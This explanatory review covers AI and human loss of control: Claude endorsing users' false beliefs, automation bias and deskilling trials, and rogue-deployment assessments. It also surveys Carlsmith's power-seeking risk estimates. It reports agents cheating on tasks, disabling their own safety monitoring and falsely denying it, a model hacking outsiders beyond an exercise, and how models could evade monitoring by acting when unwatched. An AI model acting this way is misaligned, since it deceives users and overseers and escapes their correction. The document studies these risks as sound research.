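In the worst cases, Claude agreed with users over dozens of exchanges that intelligence agencies or relatives were conspiring against them. Usually the user suggested a false belief, Claude endorsed it emphatically, and the user built on it. In other conversations, Claude declared users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Users seldom pushed back.

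The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found evidence of harm from reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and from action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because most people who regret a message probably don't return to say so.

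People seem to like these conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Ratings were below average only when users had already acted against their values or judgement, and often regretted it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

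These ratings matter because developers train assistants partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, on 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering answers were. That is better than the users' ratings might suggest, but it means this part of training gave little protection.

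In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the increase was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

The automated ratings are the study's main weakness. The researchers checked them against 350 judgements a human made on 50 conversations. Opus matched the human exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. That is good enough for a rough picture, but measuring rare events requires much greater accuracy. The severe reality distortion rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated as severe just one in 150 of all the conversations it assessed, about 735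 of those 1,140 would be false alarms, and a test on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. The screening step also missed about 12 per cent of relevant conversations in a test, which would lower the rates. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

The study also covers only one company's assistant, Claude, and examines each conversation separately. It therefore cannot show whether a person asks Claude to make one decision a day for a year, which might be the more important kind of dependence.

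### When people follow wrong advice

People may miss a machine's mistakes because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or because of *loss of skill*, when they have practised so little that they could not find the mistakes even if they looked hard. An experimenter can test for automation bias by having the machine give a wrong answer, and for loss of skill by turning the machine off. Paying closer attention can correct automation bias, but it does little for someone who no longer knows what to look for.

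In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to compare people and AI systems working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

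If an AI system gets 90 cases out of 100 right, a reviewer who corrects four of its ten mistakes but overturns eight of its correct answers lowers the total to 86. A poor reviewer can therefore do damage by trusting the system too little as well as too much.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did better than the better of the two alone when the people outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed the people. This is discouraging for human oversight, because AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023. Combining the two also led to losses in decision tasks and showed signs of a gain in creative tasks. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, the experiments varied widely, and most of them predate the widespread use of chatbots.

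Later trials with language models found a similar problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access gained little from a model that scored higher on its own, so too much trust was probably not the main problem in this trial either.

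Trials that plant errors measure automation bias more directly. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, an error rate few hospitals would accept, but rarer mistakes might be even harder to catch because people have more reason to stop checking.

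In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to receive either correct advice from a chatbot or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received some wrong advice scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small, and it doesn't show how the physicians would have done on their own, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none.

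Outside medicine, AI can influence opinions as well as answers. Sharma and colleagues cite one experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the views people expressed, and another in which a flattering model made people less willing to repair a personal conflict. These effects are harder to count as failures of checking because there is no correct answer to check against.

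### When people lose the skill

The best-known evidence of doctors losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021.

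One study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before an AI system was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

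This study was observational, so the researchers did not decide at random who used AI and when. Something else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop, a problem called confounding. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients left for ordinary colonoscopies would have had fewer of them. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences, such as age and sex, but not for unrecorded ones. The centres were also busier in the later period, when they performed 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas.

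Even when they used AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they started using it. This makes confounding more plausible, because other trials have generally found that AI raises detection. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, or something about the patients or the workload had changed. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly giving some doctors AI for several months and then testing all of them without it.

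Randomised trials show that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the library immediately afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The AI group was not significantly faster. Because the quiz came straight after the tasks, the trial does not show whether the gap would persist. It also concerns people who never acquired a skill rather than experts who lost one. The result for an organisation may be the same or worse, because someone who never learned has to start from the beginning, whereas a lapsed expert can practise again.

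### What restores checking

Better design can reduce both problems. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48 per cent, but those students did 17 per cent worse than the group without AI in an exam where nobody could use it. The version that gave hints improved practice scores by 127 per cent and largely removed the harm in the exam, but its users did no better in the exam than the group without AI.

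Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with AI advice. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who were shown the advice with an explanation, though they still sometimes followed it. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Together with the thumbs-up ratings for Claude, this suggests that a company competing for satisfied users has a reason to leave such checks out.

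Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied on it less blindly when checking was easy and when they could earn more money by being right. Over-trust is therefore partly a reasonable response to the effort of checking and the reward for it. An employer who pays reviewers by the number of cases they approve should expect little checking.

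Training works better if it includes failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience the machine making mistakes during training. These participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The physicians in Pakistan were misled even after 20 hours of learning about AI, so teaching people that a system can be wrong may not be enough. Both studies are too small to settle the question.

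In some cases, choosing carefully which work to hand over helps most. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system marked suspicious areas and sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. The trial did not test whether the radiologists would become worse at reading mammograms without AI.

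### From individual mistakes to a society that cannot reverse course

When a radiologist accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI, a colleague, a later scan or a lawsuit may reveal the mistake. Such mistakes would add up to a loss of control only if those other checks also failed and people could not take the work back or switch to another system. Experiments on individuals cannot test whether this would happen. A society could also lose control without anyone trusting machines too much, for example if a town kept faulty waterworks software running because switching it off would do more damage.

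Over-trust in AI is more dangerous when many people rely on the same system. If ten hospitals use different systems and their doctors overlook different mistakes, the hospitals can find some of those mistakes by comparing results. If all ten use the same system, their doctors may overlook the same mistakes, and the matching results will falsely reassure the hospitals.

Sharma and colleagues suggest another connection between individuals and society. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI systems that work alone. If those teams win because they are faster or more capable, but their work no longer reflects what their human members value, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing the work. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the conversation study did not test it.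 The study did not measure competition between teams, and most of its worrying cases came from people's private lives.

Loss of skill bears more directly on whether a society can reverse course, because it helps determine how much damage switching a system off would do. The study did not follow the Polish doctors without AI for long enough to show whether any skill they lost would return after a few weeks of practice or whether some of it was gone for good. Surveys of AI use don't help much here either. Gallup and the Census Bureau ask who uses AI and how often, but a town deciding whether to rely on software for its water would need to know how long it could manage without the software.

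## How governments, companies and evaluators assess loss of control

Governments, AI companies and outside evaluators usually assess loss of control by working through a scenario instead of estimating its probability. They describe a way people could lose control, list what an AI system would need for that to happen, test whether current systems have it, and judge whether safeguards would stop such a system. They rate the remaining risk in words, such as "low". These assessments mostly cover AI systems that misbehave, and much less what happens when people willingly hand over decisions.

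### From a scenario to a rating

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried this method on four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. The scenario was a "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

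METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A rogue deployment needs all three. An agent skilled enough to hide copies of itself does no harm if it never tries, and one that tries clumsily on a well-monitored network will probably fail.

URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, reports that about 16 per cent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, which is some evidence of motive. It also reports that monitoring caught more than 80 per cent of attempts in artificial scenarios, which is evidence about opportunity. Neither figure measures the probability of a rogue deployment, because an agent that cheats to finish a task may have no motive to escape, and monitoring that catches staged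 attempts might do worse against an agent with information about how it works.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. This assessment is less precise than a probability, but it identifies what was keeping the companies safe. Better models will remove that protection if it depends on agents lacking the skill to survive a search, but companies have more control over how long it lasts if it depends on good monitoring.

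### The international report and the European code

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no overall probability of loss of control. Countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. They judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. These capabilities include evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog that summarised the report. Current systems may show early signs of them.

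The report also says that experts' views on the likelihood "vary widely". Better tests of today's models would settle only part of that disagreement, because two experts can accept the same results and still disagree about how capable AI will be in ten years, whether it will tend to resist people, and whether anyone will give it enough access to succeed.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out a similar method for companies. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four "systemic risks": loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The code lists possible sources of loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. For each risk, a developer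 writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a description in words.

The code requires a developer to define levels of risk before the assessment and say which it would accept. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Each company largely chooses its own threshold, so two companies could follow the same procedure, find the same risk and make opposite decisions.

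The EU code and the *International AI Safety Report* use the word "systemic" differently. In the code, it covers loss of control of a single powerful model. In the *International AI Safety Report*, as heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it refers to effects on the labour market and threats to human autonomy, and loss of control is treated separately.

### Incidents as evidence

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its publicly released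 models were off. The incident is therefore better evidence of what the model could and would do than of what it could do without being stopped in ordinary use.

OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of its own by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The number of published cases depends on how many tasks the agents did and how hard the company looked, so it can't be read as a rate. A company that publishes no cases may have worse monitoring rather than fewer incidents.

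People can also disagree about why a model acted as it did in an incident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about Anthropic's account of incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. According to Calvin, Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later retreated from this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A misconfiguration gives a model the opportunity to hack outsiders, but doesn't by itself explain why the model does so.

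In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among the subjects that still need research.

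### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts at such an assessment. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of 15 July 2026. Anthropic's most capable models at the time were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls "Model 2".

The scenario is an AI model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen:

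- A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively sabotage it.
- It could plant hidden weaknesses in code, or corrupt training data, to help a future misaligned model.
- It could copy itself to outside computers or run unnoticed on Anthropic's own.
- It could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then considers misalignment it has seen separately from misalignment it may have missed. The missed kind could be "pervasive", appearing in a wide range of situations, or "context-dependent", appearing only in particular ones.

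| Type of misalignment | How dangerous Anthropic thinks it is | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent and severe | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive and severe | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic's case for the safeguards relies partly on a misaligned model needing many attempts to cause a catastrophe, which the company thinks is probable. It argues that many of those attempts would happen where it monitors its models, so it would probably notice at least one and respond. For example, if monitoring had a 20 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it would have about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20. That figure assumes that every attempt is equally likely to escape notice, but a model that could tell when nobody was watching might make all 20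 attempts then. Catching a later attempt would also be too late if an earlier one had already done irreversible damage, so Anthropic argues separately about irreversible threats.

Much of the argument therefore depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. If the claim is true, Anthropic's failure to find severe hidden misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but models with strong covert capabilities might have hidden it. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that this claim is wrong, that its models recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities change suddenly as they get larger.

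The rating has also risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating was "low", although Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Neither rating has a number attached, so readers cannot tell how much the estimated risk increased.

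### METR's review

METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they didn't think its argument was strong enough. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also read an internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

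These judgements are compatible. A doctor can think a test was poor and still think the patient is probably healthy, if the disease is rare at the patient's age. METR's agreement depends on what the models could do in July 2026, so it offers little reassurance about much more capable ones.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for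 automated research.

Outside reviews have limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on a single Anthropic document and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Any of the four companies in the earlier study could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also acknowledged that it needs good relationships with the companies and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk.

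Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get greater access, similar to an employee's. But when METR published its estimate of how fast the models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since speeding up rivals could itself be dangerous. But the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would normally check the evidence.

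### What these assessments leave out

One of Anthropic's eight scenarios is an AI that undermines decisions in a major government. The scenarios don't include a government that gradually stops making its own decisions because it finds an AI's advice excellent, since the AI has done nothing wrong. METR's study similarly excluded "indirect undermining" of human control, according to URIBurner. The *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on active loss of control, and the sources of risk in the EU code are mostly things a model might do, such as deceive people.

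There are practical reasons for this. An evaluator can give a model a chance to cheat and count how often it does, and a company can fix or withdraw a model that fails. No test can show whether a country could still run its tax office without AI twenty years from now, and no single company would be responsible if it couldn't. Misbehaving systems are also the more urgent problem if they might cause a catastrophe soon.

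But one could use the same method to assess a willing handover of control. If a town let software run its waterworks, the means would be the software's ability to do the job better or more cheaply than the operators, the opportunity would be the council's permission, and the motive would be the council's wish for lower bills. The safeguards would be trained staff and a working manual system, which the town could test by running the plant without the software for a day. An assessment that covered only misbehaviour would give perfectly obedient software a good rating, even if the town could no longer manage without it.

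### The dispute over willing handover

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should hand over decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that a common view inside Anthropic was that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, should have some decision-making power. Unnamed sources told Mills that some employees thought humanity would hand over authority and in many cases should. On this view, if AI is shown to cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so is irrational or even unethical. Supporters draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should use them if the evidence shows they are safer than human drivers.

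Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would want to hand decisions over to AI where lives and safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

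Other executives rejected the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) in *Newsweek*.

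Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task. He called the first "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), and compared it to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. AI, he wrote, should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He thought that letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish could save lives or bring economic gains, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop so that people could adapt to losing their jobs.

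Amodei's distinction fits most of his earlier remarks, since driving and medical care are tasks. It fits the 2024 essay less well, because deciding how to distribute a society's resources is a large part of governing it. However, he had presented this as a possibility rather than a proposal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

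The report does conflate the claim that people will hand over authority with the claim that they should, although someone can expect a handover and dread it. Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies how to preserve individual rights and agency as AI advances, told Mills that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them thought it was good. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That training is relevant if an AI seizes decisions, but not if people ask it to make them.

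Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. The charge has some merit, because OpenAI and Meta are also building systems to do more work with less supervision. But all these companies compete for customers and political support, and Anthropic, which had gone public the week before, had its own reasons to reject an unpopular view. A commercial motive doesn't make Altman's or Wang's position wrong, and someone can consistently want AI to write software while opposing letting it decide who governs.

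The harder problem is that governing consists largely of tasks. An AI that assesses one disability benefit claim is completing a task. An AI that assesses every claim, hears the appeals and drafts the next version of the rules is doing much of the governing, even if an elected parliament approved each step and could in principle reverse it. Amodei's distinction clearly rules out appointing an AI as ruler, but neither it nor Altman's and Wang's statements specify where people should stop handing over such tasks.

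Amodei did say that people may need to set a limit on one task, building the next generation of AI. He argued that if AI does this without enough human supervision, its capabilities could advance too fast for people to control or adapt to. Anthropic has already handed much of that work to Claude. According to The Straits Times, the company said Claude had written more than 90 per cent of its code by September and was speeding up development of the next model.

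## Estimates built by multiplying the steps of an argument

One could estimate the probability of METR's rogue deployment by multiplying the chance that AI agents have the means, the chance that they have a motive given the means, and the chance that they have an opportunity given both. Several writers have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe this way. Critics think the method gives estimates that are too low.

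### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is one of the most detailed examples. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. Such a system need not be AGI, because it has to excel at only some of the tasks that bring power.

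His argument is that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they would meet, than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
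5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The table multiplies his figures step by step, then repeats this with each figure raised by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far | Raised by ten points | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
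| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 67.5% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 50% | 33.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 75% | 25.3% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 12.7% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% | 12.7% |

The first figure is his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in detail. For the second, he gives a 20 per cent chance that collections of specialised tools will do most of the work, so that few people need systems that plan. He is least sure how to think about the third. Training selects systems by how they behave and doesn't give developers direct control over the systems' objectives. But testing may expose many problems, and developers have reasons not to release a system they can't trust.

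The fourth figure reflects his pessimism about international coordination and his expectation that less careful developers will go ahead. The fifth is lower because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from humans losing all power. He says he has not thought much about the sixth.

### Why the figures must be conditional

Each figure after the first is a conditional probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the fifth premise is the chance that people permanently lose power *if* AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. His unconditional chance that all this happens is about 5 per cent. Someone who mistakenly entered 5 per cent at that step would count the earlier doubts twice and get a total of about 0.6 per cent.

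Conditional probabilities also account for premises that tend to be true together. If governments are bad at controlling technology, both large accidents and a failure to recover from them become more likely. A forecaster who imagines a world where the accidents have happened should therefore expect its governments to be worse than average at controlling technology, and raise the probability of a failure to recover.

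### How much the total moves

Raising every premise by ten percentage points increases the final estimate from 5.1 per cent to 12.7 per cent, and lowering every premise by ten points reduces it to 1.6 per cent. Few people could say whether their confidence in such a premise is 40 per cent or 50, so the final estimate is much less certain than any single step suggests.

Carlsmith found the same when he tried his own low and high values, which gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

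The total also depends on how much of the argument has already come true. Companies now sell AI agents and compete to make them more capable, which supports the first two premises. Treating both as certain would nearly double the total, to 9.9 per cent, even if Carlsmith's other figures, including those for how hard alignment is and how well people would respond to accidents, stayed the same.

### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

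Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and give their own figures, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Half of the twelve outside reviewers put the total at 2 per cent or less. The highest figure, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was more than 77 per cent, and the lowest, from the philosopher David Thorstad, was 0.00002 per cent.

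The company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions. They answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Daniel Kokotajlo | David Thorstad | Superforecasters |
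|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 25% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
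| Overall answer given | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree on when such systems will be feasible and whether losing power to them would be a catastrophe. They disagree enormously, and nearly all of the disagreement is about the four premises in between. Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith on three of the six premises, but his overall estimate is a tenth as large. He expected AI to develop more slowly, thought people could correct failures more easily, and suspected that AI systems that escaped correction might have values that were only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones.

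The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. The estimates for each premise show that their total was only 1 per cent mainly because they expected people to contain the damage, not because they doubted that powerful AI was coming or that it would be hard to align.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat in response but did not move far towards their figures. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how well their record on short-range questions predicts their accuracy about 2070. He also considered the sixth premise largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives them no special authority. That is a good reason not to defer to them on the sixth premise, but it does not apply to the fifth, where their 5 per cent differs even more from his 40.

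### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the main danger of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts his example, a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each, which made his overall chance at most 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

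Silver may have been right at the start that Trump would probably lose. His mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already won four times would still have only an even chance at each later stage. Yudkowsky calls the method of multiplying stages "doomed". He thinks people rarely adjust their later figures enough when they only imagine the earlier steps coming true. He adds that people forget there may be other routes to the same result, and that they tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

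Soares applied this to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people assign a probability of about 50 per cent to any claim they are unsure of, multiplying six claims gives about 1.6 per cent and multiplying three gives 12.5 per cent, whatever the claims are about. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method. Soares's own estimate also fell, though by less, from 77 per cent with three premises to 69 per cent with six, even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

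Soares also reversed the argument. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would put the chance of survival at 22.5 per cent and the chance of catastrophe at 77.5 per cent. His *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) argues that most possible outcomes are ruinous and few allow survival. On that view, an estimate should multiply the steps to survival.

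Carlsmith replied that survival does not require all three. For example, people might have less than 20 years and still succeed. He also thinks some claims do have many parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. In such cases, multiplying the probabilities of the parts is right. A forecaster has to find the steps an event actually requires and make any common cause, such as government incompetence, a separate premise.

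Carlsmith's premises do better on this test than Silver's stages. Almost any story in which AI seizes power includes enormous damage and people losing power, so these steps are not superfluous. The other premises have exceptions. For example, a developer might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even when there is little incentive to. Carlsmith therefore describes his total as a lower bound, though he would add only a percentage point or two for such cases.

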